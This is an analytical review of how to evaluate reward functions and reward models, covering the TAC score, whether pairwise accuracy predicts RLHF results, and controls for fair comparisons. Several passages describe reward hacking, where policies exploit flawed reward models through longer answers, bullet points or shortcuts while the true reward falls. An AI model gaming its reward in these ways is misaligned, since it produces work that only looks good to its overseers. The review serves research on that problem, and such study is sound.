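*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* argues for judging a reward by the TAC rather than by the performance of a policy trained on it. The paper learns rewards for setting pandemic lockdowns, dosing insulin and controlling motorway traffic. It objects that training a policy takes resources and that the policy shows only what the reward ranks highest. The TAC tests how the reward ranks all the trajectories in the set, if the set is sufficiently large and diverse.

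This is a good reason to use a ranking test if the best option may later become unreachable. But it doesn't follow that the TAC is better at predicting how a policy trained on the reward will perform. In the earlier counting examples, a reward function could have a high TAC and still rank the worst trajectory first.

The argument also depends on the sample being large and diverse. The paper uses 500 trajectories per evaluation, which is plenty judging by the Hungry-Thirsty results. These trajectories form 124,750 pairs, which carry about as much information as 1,100 independent pairs, according to the formula for random rankings.

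Diversity is the sample's weaker point, because all 500 trajectories came from checkpoints of policies in training on the true reward. They should range from poor to good behaviour, but they probably leave out much of what an agent would do if it optimised a flawed candidate reward. A high score on such a sample is evidence that the candidate rewards progress towards the intended behaviour, but much weaker evidence that it ranks that behaviour above every shortcut. The paper trained no policies on its learned rewards, so it didn't check this directly.

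The mix of trajectories also affects the size of the score. One of the paper's true rewards for insulin dosing subtracts ten trillion if the patient dies, so every trajectory that ends in death ranks below every one that doesn't. Suppose a candidate reward penalises death and ignores everything else. It correctly ranks each pair containing one death and one survival, and it ties all other pairs. The table shows its TAC for different samples of 500 trajectories.

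| Trajectories ending in death | TAC |
|---|---|
| 250 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.14 |

The candidate and its optimal policy are the same in every row. If deaths are more common early in training, simply taking more checkpoints from that stage would raise the score.

Some of the paper's scores also benefit from the learned reward having received information from the trajectories later used to test it. The method learns from preferences between imagined trajectories, each consisting only of totals for a few features, such as the number of critical cases. The true reward can't score these directly, so for the simulated preferences the researchers fitted a substitute that reproduced the true ranking of the 500 evaluation trajectories. The experiments in which a language model labelled the preferences from a written description of the task don't have this problem.

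The imagined trajectories also show that variety helps only when it is in features that matter. The researchers normally drew these trajectories from a small set of features designed by a language model. When they drew them from the insulin simulator's 96 raw variables instead, the TAC fell from 0.74 to 0.44 for one true reward and from 0.71 to 0.07 for the other. They attribute the drop to the fact that the method selects pairs on which plausible rewards disagree. With so many irrelevant variables, most of that disagreement had nothing to do with the objective.

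A designer with enough compute for some training can combine the two approaches by training an agent on the highest-scoring candidate, adding its trajectories to the sample and asking the expert to rank them. If the agent has found a shortcut, the new comparisons should lower the candidate's score. The Gran Turismo system collects data this way, with each round adding comparisons between agents trained on its own rewards. This requires at least one training run per round, whereas computing a score in advance was meant to reduce the amount of training.

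## Do more accurate reward models train better language models?

Researchers who train language models usually choose a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, which is the TAC on another scale when there are no ties. Several groups have tested whether this works by training language models with reward models of different accuracy and comparing the results. Most compared ten reward models or fewer.

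### Training and selection

In RLHF, the language model is the policy, and the reward model scores each answer y to a prompt x as r(x, y). The most common training algorithm in these studies is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method that keeps each update small.

A reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it learned from, so trainers often add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model π₀. The policy π then maximises

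average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π‖π₀).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] over the policy's own answers. An answer that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start contributes log 10, or about 2.3. A larger β penalizes drift from the starting policy more heavily. The best policy for this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. If β is 0.5 and one answer scores one point higher than another, the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's grows by a factor of about 7.4.

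Best-of-n selection picks among n of a language model's answers without changing the model. The selected answers drift from the starting model by about log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. Selection can only return answers that the starting model already writes occasionally. A flaw in the reward model can do more harm in training, which can reach answers that the starting model would almost never write.

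### When the true reward starts to fall

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the harm from optimising a language model against an imperfect reward model. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement and treated its score as the true reward. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and tracked both scores. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the true reward rose at first, then levelled off and often fell.

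With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fitted the gain in true reward:

best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. The true reward peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. Larger reward models had later and higher peaks. Adding a KL penalty didn't raise the true reward at a given amount of drift, so in these experiments it worked much like stopping early.

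Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs stand up to optimisation equally well. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* found that accuracy gives no such assurance. It starts from a simple model in which the candidate reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Optimising the candidate reward then yields a real gain, but only a share s of the apparent one. The paper computes the relation between s and the pairwise accuracy A numerically, but it simplifies to

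s = sin²(π(A − ½)).

With a reward model that is 75% accurate, half of the apparent gain is real, and with one that is 90% accurate, about 90% is. The true reward never falls in this mathematical model, because noise that is independent of the answer's quality only reduces the gain.

The experiments didn't always follow the formula. When one reward model served as the true reward, best-of-n selection with the other reward models hardly ever lowered it. When a different one did, selection with nearly all of the others lowered the true reward noticeably, although the accuracies were similar. The errors in the second case must have been more than independent noise. Some kinds of answer probably scored too high consistently, and stronger selection picked more of them.

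Answer length is one such error. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, a report on a family of reasoning models, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters and used each to train the same 7-billion-parameter language model. With the smallest reward model, the language model raised its reward mainly by writing longer answers. Its score on ArenaHard, a test in which a strong language model judges answers to hard prompts, was much lower after correcting for style. With the largest, answer lengths stayed stable. Training with the smaller reward models also required a KL penalty and rescaled rewards to prevent collapse, while training with the largest required neither.

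### Does accuracy predict the result?

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* measured the relationship in a synthetic setting. The researchers trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. Each model served in turn as the true reward, with the other nine as candidates, giving 90 combinations. They optimised the language model, also Llama-3-8B-Instruct, against every reward model by best-of-n selection and by PPO without a KL penalty.

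For each combination, they calculated the share of the possible improvement that the candidate reward achieved:

[J(π) − J(π₀)] / [J(π\*) − J(π₀)].

J is the average true reward, and π₀ is the starting model. π is the policy optimised against the candidate reward, and π\* is the policy optimised against the true reward with the same settings. Accuracy was measured on RewardBench, a public collection of prompts, each with a better and a worse answer.

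The Spearman correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.753 for best-of-n and 0.610 for PPO. Kendall's coefficients were 0.656 and 0.465, so, ignoring ties, the more accurate of two reward models gave the better result about 83% of the time with best-of-n and 73% with PPO. The paper calls the relationship weak because reward models of similar accuracy often led to quite different results. The setting is also narrow, since the ten reward models differed mainly in how many of their labels were wrong, while public reward models also differ in data, size and architecture.

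*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* used nine public reward models to tune copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then had visitors to the Chatbot Arena website vote on the answers. Accuracy on human preference pairs predicted the votes better than the other measures. The tuning method was direct preference optimisation, which learns from a fixed set of ranked answers. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, object that this limits the test to static data. A policy that keeps generating new answers during training has more opportunity to find the reward model's weaknesses.

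Malik and colleagues tested reward models in both best-of-n selection and policy training for *RewardBench 2* (2025), a harder benchmark with new prompts. According to Lai and colleagues' summary, benchmark scores correlated strongly with best-of-n performance but often failed to predict how good a policy was after training. This was partly because a high-scoring reward model could train a policy badly if the two came from different base models. Accuracy on a fixed benchmark can't reflect this because it doesn't depend on which policy the reward model will train.

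Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with the first RewardBench. Reward models with low scores usually trained poor policies, but the one with the highest score didn't always train the best. They suspect that the benchmark is nearly saturated above 90 and that further gains mean little. They give no figures for the cases in which the top scorer didn't train the best policy. In the comparison they report, the four reward models scored 92.0, 93.2, 93.6 and 95.2 in order of size, and the largest trained the best policy on ArenaHard with style control. Its policy's accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, was also about 3% higher than that of the policy trained with the smallest, while results on programming differed by less than 1%.

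Even the reward model that scored 95.2 made the policy worse on one benchmark. It raised an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model's ArenaHard score from 71.7 to 89.9 but lowered its score on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey exact instructions such as a word limit, from 66.3 to 45.5. Whether it trained a better policy therefore depends on the benchmark. Wang and colleagues explain that the qualities people prefer in an answer can conflict with strict constraints. A later stage of training, with rewards for obeying such constraints, reversed the drop.

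### Which answers should the test compare?

An accuracy score depends on the answers in the test pairs, just as a TAC score depends on the trajectories. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* varied these pairs while keeping the reward models and policies the same.

The quality of the answers being compared clearly affected how well a reward model's accuracy predicted the policy's performance. The researchers ranked many answers to each prompt by true reward, then drew the better and worse answer of each pair from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy was most predictive for best-of-n when the better answer came from the middle and the worse one from lower down, and for PPO when the better answer came from near the top and the worse one from the middle. PPO changes the policy more than best-of-n does, so its answers end up near the top of the ranking, where the reward model has to distinguish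 good answers from very good ones.

Which language model wrote the test answers mattered less. When the answers came from the model to be trained, the correlation for PPO was 0.648, slightly above the 0.610 for RewardBench's own mixture. For best-of-n, it was 0.644, well below the mixture's 0.753.

Prompts had a less consistent effect. With best-of-n, accuracy on programming pairs had a correlation of 0.717 with results on programming prompts, and the equivalent correlation for mathematics was 0.610. With PPO, the correlation for mathematics was only 0.145. The researchers suggest that different kinds of prompt influence one another when a single policy trains on all of them. They also had GPT-4o rewrite some of the test prompts. Accuracy became a weaker predictor of PPO results as GPT-4o rewrote more prompts, even when the rewriting kept the meaning.

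Collecting five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. These gains are smaller than the variation between random draws of the pairs. More answers also take more labelling. When the researchers fixed the number of comparisons, extra answers per prompt still helped for best-of-n but made no significant difference for PPO.

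Changing the form of the test can even change how reward models rank. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built from cases of cognitive behavioural therapy. The preferred answer is the counsellor's reply in the original case, and the rejected answers contain subtle mistakes that a language model introduced on purpose. DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked ninth of 16 reward models at choosing between two replies, with 78% accuracy, but first at picking the counsellor's reply out of five, with 73%. The model that ranked first on pairs, with 86%, picked the right reply out of five 67% of the time. Choosing among five replies is closer to best-of-n selection, where one overrated answer among many is enough to cause a mistake.

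### Can a moderately accurate reward model be the best?

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported that reward models of moderate accuracy trained better language models than the most accurate ones did. They used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older family of small language models, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. The researchers saved versions of these reward models after 2 to 5,730 training steps, with accuracy ranging from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. They stopped a PPO run if the language model's KL divergence from its starting model passed a threshold. Moderate accuracy gave the best results for all three qualities and all three model sizes.

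The evaluators are a weak point. Three further reward models, with accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, scored the finished language models. Each was less than one percentage point more accurate than the best reward model used in training for the same quality. An evaluator that gets between a fifth and a third of its test cases wrong may favour a policy for the wrong reasons. Shared errors alone can't explain the result, though, because evaluators that made the same mistakes as the most accurate training reward models should have scored the policies trained on those models too highly.

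How the researchers looked for the best policy may also have contributed. They measured performance at regular intervals for many reward models and picked the highest measurements. Each range has only one most accurate reward model but many of middling accuracy. If the measurements are noisy, the highest will often come from the middle by chance.

Accuracy also varied with how long the reward models trained. Longer training can make a reward model more accurate on test data but also fit it too closely to its training data, which would make it less reliable on the new answers a policy writes. Chen and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, but they didn't test the reward models on such answers. Greater reward variance, which can speed up learning, explains only part of the results. The reward models that produced the best language models gave more variable scores than the most accurate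 ones for relevance and completeness, but less variable scores for factuality.

"Accuracy" here is also a different measure, the share of yes-or-no classifications that are correct. A classifier can score well on it and still be poor at ranking two answers in the same class.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they used one dataset, one family of language models and one reward-model architecture. Their experiment is evidence that the most accurate reward model isn't always the best choice, but it doesn't give a reason to prefer moderate accuracy in general. In the Nemotron-Cascade comparison, which used much larger models, the most accurate of four reward models produced the best policy.

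### Right answers for the wrong reasons

More recent work compares generative reward models, which are language models that read two answers, write out their reasoning and then pick the better one. Lai and colleagues compared two of these models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had almost the same pairwise accuracy on three benchmarks: 74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3, 87.9% and 88.5% on RewardBench 2, and 65.2% and 65.1% on a third set of human preferences.

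Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B were each used as the judge to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B, with PPO. The judge compared every new answer with a reference answer from another model and gave a reward of +1 if the new answer was better and −1 otherwise. Both policies earned steadily more reward. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B also kept improving on tests of mathematics, science, programming and conversation, but the one trained with RRM-32B got worse on them.

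The two judges differed in their stated reasons. In one of the paper's examples, a user has frozen during a presentation, and a judge correctly prefers the more sympathetic reply, but only because it has bullet points. A policy trained with such a judge can learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy. Lai and colleagues had Gemini-3-Pro write or compile reference reasons for each pair and check whether the judge's reasons matched them. On HelpSteer3, 40% of Qwen3-14B's correct choices had unsound reasons, compared with 59% of RRM-32B's. The paper's fidelity score, which counts only correct choices with sound reasons, was 44.5 for Qwen3-14B and 30.6 for RRM-32B.

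They also trained new judges, rewarding some for correct labels alone and others only when both the label and the reasons were right. The table shows how each judge did on HelpSteer3 and, in the last column, the average score over eight tests of the policy trained with it. Before training, the policy averaged 53.9 on those tests.

| Judge | Label accuracy | Fidelity score | Policy after training |
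|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9 | 39.5 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on labels | 72.9 | 40.4 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on labels and reasons | 73.1 | 47.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on labels | 75.5 | 40.1 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on labels and reasons | 76.3 | 54.0 | 61.7 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 30.6 | about 54.8 |

The Pearson correlation with the policy's performance was 0.366 for label accuracy and 0.947 for the fidelity score. The paper doesn't report how many judges these figures include, and its table of results leaves out RRM-32B. The figures almost certainly include the seven judges above, because correlations calculated from those seven match the published ones on all three benchmarks if RRM-32B's policy scored about 54.8.

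Most of the contrast comes from one judge, RRM-32B. Without it, the correlation on HelpSteer3 is 0.81 for label accuracy and 0.90 for the fidelity score. On the other two benchmarks, the correlation for label accuracy rises from 0.38 and 0.22 to about 0.66 and 0.65, while the correlation for the fidelity score stays at 0.81 or above. The fidelity score is still the better predictor, but label accuracy also appears to have some predictive value.

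RRM-32B is also the only one of the seven not built on a Qwen3 model, the family the policy belongs to. Its failure could therefore be another case of the mismatch that Malik and colleagues found. The reasons may still have caused the failure, but this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

The fidelity score counts a judge's valid reasons as wrong if they differ from the reference. In a check of 53 cases, Gemini-3-Pro's verdicts agreed well with those of human annotators (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect). Two of the seven judges were also trained to meet nearly the same standard that the score measures. The policies trained with these two judges improved on separate tests, so the training method seems to work. But judges that scored high without such training would be a fairer test of whether the score predicts how good a policy will be.

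### How much can a handful of reward models show?

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models recognise what a particular user wants. It uses pairs of answers that are both of good general quality, but only one meets the user's criteria. The researchers used six reward models to optimise a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, through best-of-16 selection and through PPO without a KL penalty. A larger language model that knew the user's criteria scored the policy's answers from 0 to 1. The figures below are averages over three subject areas, and the policy scored 0.136 before any optimisation.

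| Reward model | Accuracy | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The most accurate of the six reward models gave the best results in both best-of-16 selection and PPO training, but the least accurate, which was right only slightly more often than chance, came second in both. All six improved the answers in selection, but two produced PPO policies that were worse than the starting model, as the work on over-optimisation would suggest.

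The Spearman correlation between accuracy and performance was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Ma and colleagues call this a strong relationship, mainly because two older benchmarks did worse, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. But six reward models are too few to distinguish these figures. With six points, a correlation of 0.37 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.6 to 0.9, and only a correlation of at least 0.89 would be statistically significant. Leaving out the smallest InternLM2 model would raise the correlations to 0.70 for best-of-16 and 0.90 for PPO.

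The paper defends its rankings by noting that each accuracy was measured on about a thousand pairs per subject area. That makes the accuracy estimates for these six reward models fairly precise, but it doesn't show whether six other reward models would produce the same relationship between accuracy and performance.

Zhou and colleagues trained no policies, but they report a correlation of 0.70 between scores on their counselling benchmark and the results of best-of-16 selection (p = 0.036), and 0.63 for RewardBench 2 (p = 0.067). The p-values correspond to nine reward models, so the gap between the two benchmarks could easily be chance. The task metric also resembles the counselling benchmark, since it measures how similar the selected reply is to a reference counsellor's reply, and the benchmark rewards preferring the counsellor's reply to flawed alternatives. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge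 that textual similarity doesn't fully capture whether a reply is good therapy.

The studies disagree most about how strongly accuracy correlates with performance after training, and even about whether the correlation is positive. It was 0.61 across the ten synthetic reward models, 0.37 in each of the two small sets from 2026, and negative across the six reward models that Razin and colleagues tested. The last three correlations are too uncertain to contradict the first. The choice of reward models also affects the results. Including some very bad reward models can produce a high correlation even if accuracy barely predicts performance among the good ones. In R-Align, all the accuracies lie between 73% and 76%, which makes any relationship hard to detect.

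The studies more consistently show that reward models of similar accuracy can train very different policies. This happened in the synthetic experiments and with public reward models. A few clear cases are enough to establish it, whereas estimating a correlation takes many. The synthetic experiments and RewardBench 2 also provide fairly consistent evidence that accuracy predicts the results of selecting responses better than the results of training. Personalized RewardBench found a slightly higher correlation for PPO, but the difference is too uncertain to count against this.

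## What must a study control to compare reward designs fairly?

When an agent trained on one reward outperforms an agent trained on another, alignment is only one possible reason. Wang and colleagues, who proposed the PPAC, warn that judging a reward by the policy it trains confuses the quality of the reward with the success of training. Unstable training can make a good reward look bad, and an agent can make a flawed reward look good by exploiting it. They therefore score each reward without training a policy on it. A study of whether alignment predicts performance has to train policies, so it must hold everything else constant or vary it in the same way for every reward.

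### Reward overfitting

Designers who test every reward with the same algorithm tend to keep the reward that suits that algorithm. Booth and colleagues call the combination of algorithm, hyperparameters (values set before training, such as the learning rate) and environment a learning context. A reward overfits if it outperforms some alternative in the contexts where the designer tested it but does worse than that alternative over the full range of contexts that matter.

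To see how common this is, they trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 sets of Hungry-Thirsty weights, with ten agents per set and 2,000 episodes per agent. They ranked the rewards by total steps without hunger during training, then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked them again. They also compared four algorithms, using 107 rewards written by people and 5,000 episodes per agent. The table gives Kendall's correlation between the rankings.

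| Contexts compared | Rewards | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| The other four pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

A reward's rank in one context barely predicted its rank in another. For example, agents trained on [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] averaged about 47 steps without hunger per episode with a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 6 with a discount factor of 0.99. Booth and colleagues trained 1,000 agents in each context to confirm the difference.

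The starting estimates may explain this example. Under this reward, an agent that is always hungry or thirsty loses 1 at every step. If the episode never ended, its return would be −5 with a discount factor of 0.8 and −100 with 0.99. Estimates that start at zero encourage exploration until they have fallen most of the way to these values. The fall takes about 20 times as long with 0.99, and training may end before then.

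The best rewards in two of the contexts fit this explanation. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best reward was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], under which permanent hunger is worth −5. With a discount factor of 0.5, it was [−1, −1, 0, 1], under which permanent hunger is worth −2. The first reward is also perfectly aligned, since it equals 0.55 times the true reward, minus 0.05. With both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the true reward.

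The low correlations probably overstate the problem. Booth and colleagues had already removed many rewards that would fail in any context, and including them would have raised the correlations. Averages over ten agents are also noisy, so even two batches of ten agents in the same context would not correlate perfectly. The correlation between such batches would be the right baseline.

Picking out the most extreme results also exaggerates them. When Booth and colleagues retested [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], the reward that had worked for DDQN but not for A2C, the gap between the two algorithms was about half its original size.

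### How 30 practitioners designed their rewards

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience, mostly PhD students, design rewards for Hungry-Thirsty. Each had an hour to choose the four weights, an algorithm and its hyperparameters, and had to train at least three agents. The ten whose agents performed best earned a bonus. The first 12 participants worked on the 6 by 6 grid and struggled, so the other 18 got the 4 by 4 grid.

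Participants tried an average of 4.1 different rewards. All but one added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the sparse true reward. Most (83%) chose weights by asking how good it was to be in each state, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant reasoned that being hungry but not thirsty was better than being thirsty but not hungry, and settled on [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1], a reward for which the optimal policy is to drink forever.

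The researchers checked each final reward by computing its optimal policy and comparing it with the optimal policy under the true reward. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards (83%) passed, compared with only 14 (47%) when food and water were in opposite corners.

The reward [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1] passed the easier test and failed the harder one. A rough calculation for the 4 by 4 grid shows why. Each meal eaten without thirst earns 0.5 more than standing at the water, but each thirsty step on the way back earns 0.55 less. If the food is three steps away, an average trip gains about 3.6 from meals and loses about 1.5 on the way back. If it is nine steps away, thirst often cuts the trip short, and the agent gains about 1.9 and loses about 3.4.

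To measure overfitting, the researchers trained DDQN, PPO and A2C agents on every reward that each participant had tried. They counted a participant as overfitting if, with any of the three algorithms, an abandoned reward led to at least 20,000 more steps without hunger (four per episode) than the final one. By that definition, 15 of 22 participants (68%) overfitted. The 22 exclude eight participants who had tried only one reward or had submitted one that failed even the easier test.

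The 68% figure is uncertain. With about three abandoned rewards and three algorithms, a typical participant had about nine chances to be counted in that figure, and noise in the ten-agent averages could have produced some of the gaps. An hour was also too short to test a reward thoroughly, so some participants may have picked the wrong reward without fitting it to their algorithm.

In one case, poor performance seems to have come from the scale of the reward. A participant tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1] but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100]. DDQN agents averaged about 28 steps without hunger per episode on the first reward and 0.2 on the second. Divided by 100, the submitted reward is [−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1], which is close to the first.

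### Reward scale

Multiplying a reward by 100 leaves the TAC unchanged. It also doesn't change which actions tabular Q-learning chooses if the estimates start at zero and the agent explores by occasionally acting at random, because every estimate grows by the same factor. But a neural network has to predict values 100 times as large, and its prediction errors grow too. A learning rate that suited the original reward may then make training unstable.

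The reward's scale also matters for algorithms that give the agent a bonus for acting unpredictably. Soft actor-critic (SAC), which Muslimani and colleagues used in Lunar Lander, maximises the return plus a temperature times the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness. The best policy for this objective makes one action e^(Δ/temperature) times as likely as another, where Δ is the difference in their estimated values. With a temperature of 0.2 and a Δ of 0.1, the better action is 1.65 times as likely. Multiplying the reward by 100 raises Δ to 10, so the agent almost always picks the better action and explores much less. Versions of SAC that adjust the temperature automatically avoid most of this effect.

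Participants in the Lunar Lander study chose bonuses for a safe landing that ranged from 5 to 10,000, so some of the differences in landing success could reflect the scale of the rewards. This bias favours rewards at the scale the algorithm's settings were chosen for, which on a public benchmark is often the scale of the supplied reward. Researchers can remove the bias by rescaling every reward so that returns vary by the same amount over one fixed set of trajectories, or by tuning the scale separately for each reward.

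### Tuning, seeds and stopping points

Hyperparameters tuned on one reward give that reward an advantage. Similarly, a reward fitted to one algorithm can bias comparisons between algorithms. Booth and colleagues describe a study that removes one component of an algorithm to see whether it matters. If designers fitted the reward to the full algorithm, performance may drop because the reward no longer suits the reduced algorithm, even if the component is useless.

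Studies can tune rewards equally in different ways. Singh and colleagues gave each Hungry-Thirsty reward the learning and exploration rates that suited it best. In the same task, Muslimani and colleagues averaged over 18 combinations of these rates and three algorithms. Averaging penalises a reward that works well only with particular settings, even if a designer could easily find them. Reporting the best combination avoids this problem, but luck can inflate the result. If 18 combinations are equally good and their measured results differ only by noise, the best result will be about 1.8 standard deviations above the average. A study can avoid both problems by giving every reward the same number of tuning runs, choosing the settings from those runs, and measuring performance with new random seeds.

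Random seeds matter because two training runs with otherwise identical settings can end very differently. Booth and colleagues cite Henderson and colleagues' *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018) for concerns about this variance and about the high cost of experiments.

Testing each agent many times doesn't make up for training only a few agents. In Lunar Lander, Muslimani and colleagues measured each hand-tuned reward with 125 landing attempts by only five agents. Suppose that half of all training runs produce an agent that always lands and half produce one that never does. The standard error of the success rate is then 22 percentage points with five agents, but treating the 125 attempts as independent would give 4.5 points. One reward in the study had a success rate of exactly 60%, as would happen if three of its agents always landed and two never did.

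Leaving out bad runs makes a method look better. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* reports average race placings for all ten runs of its system, for the best five, and for the best one, but its more detailed racing measures cover only the best five runs of each method. If results follow a normal distribution, the best five of ten average about 0.7 standard deviations above the average of all ten. The method with the most variable results gains the most, so applying the same rule to every method doesn't make the comparison fair.

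The same applies to choosing among versions of the agent saved during a run. The best of ten equally good versions will appear about 1.5 standard deviations better than average, and a reward that causes erratic learning benefits most from this selection. Using the last version, or the average of the last few, avoids this bias. If researchers want the best version, they should choose it with one set of test episodes and measure it with another.

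A short training run favours rewards that are easy to learn from, even if a better-aligned reward would eventually train a better policy. Longer training can reverse the ranking and also gives an agent more time to exploit a flawed reward. Researchers should therefore show the whole learning curve and say whether it had levelled off.

Reusing experience from earlier training also favors some rewards over others. In the Gran Turismo system, agents in later rounds learned partly from the stored experience of the previous round's best agent. This sped up training, but it probably helped most when the new reward encouraged driving similar to that agent's. The researchers trained their final agents without this experience.

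### Changes in the task

The discount factor can change both a reward's alignment and how easily an algorithm learns from it. If researchers tune the discount factor separately for each reward, they need to compute each reward's TAC with the discount factor chosen for it. The task metric should be the same for every reward, with no discounting unless the designers care more about early results.

Alignment can also depend on the layout of the environment. In the Hungry-Thirsty user study, all the ranked trajectories came from a single layout, with food and water in neighbouring corners, but the researchers trained agents in varied layouts. A reward such as [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], whose optimal policy is right only in the easier layouts, could therefore get too high an alignment score. The trajectories should cover the same layouts as training, in similar proportions. The two trajectories in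 each compared pair should still share a layout and start state, so that shaping can't affect the score through the start state.

The way episodes end can favour some rewards over others. If failure ends an episode, the agent may learn to fail quickly when the reward is negative at every step, and to stall when it is positive at every step. Researchers should use the same ending rules for the scored trajectories as for training, and should distinguish a real ending from a time limit. An algorithm that treats the 200-step limit in Hungry-Thirsty as a real ending will count no rewards after it, while one that doesn't will estimate what the agent would have earned by continuing.

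The score should combine rewards the same way training does. The Gran Turismo system's version of the TAC uses the average reward per step instead of the total. Suppose one clip earns 1 per step for 100 steps and another earns 1.1 per step for 50. The shorter clip has the higher average, but the undiscounted totals are 100 and 55, so an agent that maximises the total would favour the longer clip. This matters less in a long race, where all agents drive for a similar time.

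### Measuring performance and alignment

Researchers should decide before seeing the results whether their main measure is final performance or the area under the learning curve. The area gives more credit to rewards that work quickly, which matters if the agent does its real job while learning. Final performance matters more if the agent starts work after training. Among the 12 Hungry-Thirsty rewards that trained working policies in the user study, the two measures gave the same order for 63 of the 66 pairs. They can differ much more elsewhere. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, some rewards at first improved a language model faster than the true reward did, but levelled off sooner.

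A study should score all agents by the same standard, never by the return under each agent's own candidate reward. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to specify the task and once as a training aid that designers can adjust like any other hyperparameter. The specification then stays the same whichever reward an agent trains on.

Using one judge for both alignment and performance can make the two correlate even if they are otherwise unrelated. Suppose a judge favors smooth driving, which has nothing to do with the objective, and this preference accounts for 30% of the variance in both the alignment scores and the performance ratings. If the rest of the variance in each is unrelated, the two will still have a correlation of 0.3. The Gran Turismo system has this weakness because one vision-language model supplied the preferences for the TAC and also picked the best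 agents. Separate judges remove this bias unless they share the preference.

The Hungry-Thirsty user study used the task metric both to rank trajectories and to evaluate policies. That metric counts steps without hunger, so a person's preferences can't bias the comparison in this way. But the study shows how well the TAC works with a perfect expert, and real experts make mistakes when they rank trajectories.

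Labelling mistakes shrink the differences between scores. People make more mistakes on close pairs, so these mistakes obscure differences between two good rewards the most. Having judges label some pairs twice shows how consistent they are.

The source of the test trajectories can bias the comparison in either direction. A good agent's trajectories raise the TAC of the reward that trained it, as in the Gran Turismo test, and using the same agent to measure performance exaggerates the correlation between TAC and performance. If the agent has instead found a shortcut, its trajectories lower the reward's TAC, while an equally bad shortcut in another reward goes undetected because no agent was trained on that reward. The test set should include trajectories from agents trained on every candidate reward or on none of them, and the agents that supply trajectories should not also be used to measure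 performance.

### How measurement error hides a correlation

Random error in either measurement makes the relationship between alignment and performance look weaker than it is. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between the rewards. It is also the correlation to expect between two independent repeats. If the errors are independent,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of alignment × reliability of performance).

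If the true correlation is 0.8, the alignment score has a reliability of 0.7 and the performance measure has a reliability of 0.6, the observed correlation will be about 0.8 × √0.42, or 0.52. With the same reliabilities, a true correlation of 1 would appear as about 0.65.

More training runs would make the performance estimate more reliable. If the average of one set of runs has reliability ρ, the average of k times as many runs has reliability kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ). With four times as many runs, the reliability of performance rises from 0.6 to 0.86 and the observed correlation rises to 0.62. More labelled pairs would similarly make the alignment score more reliable.

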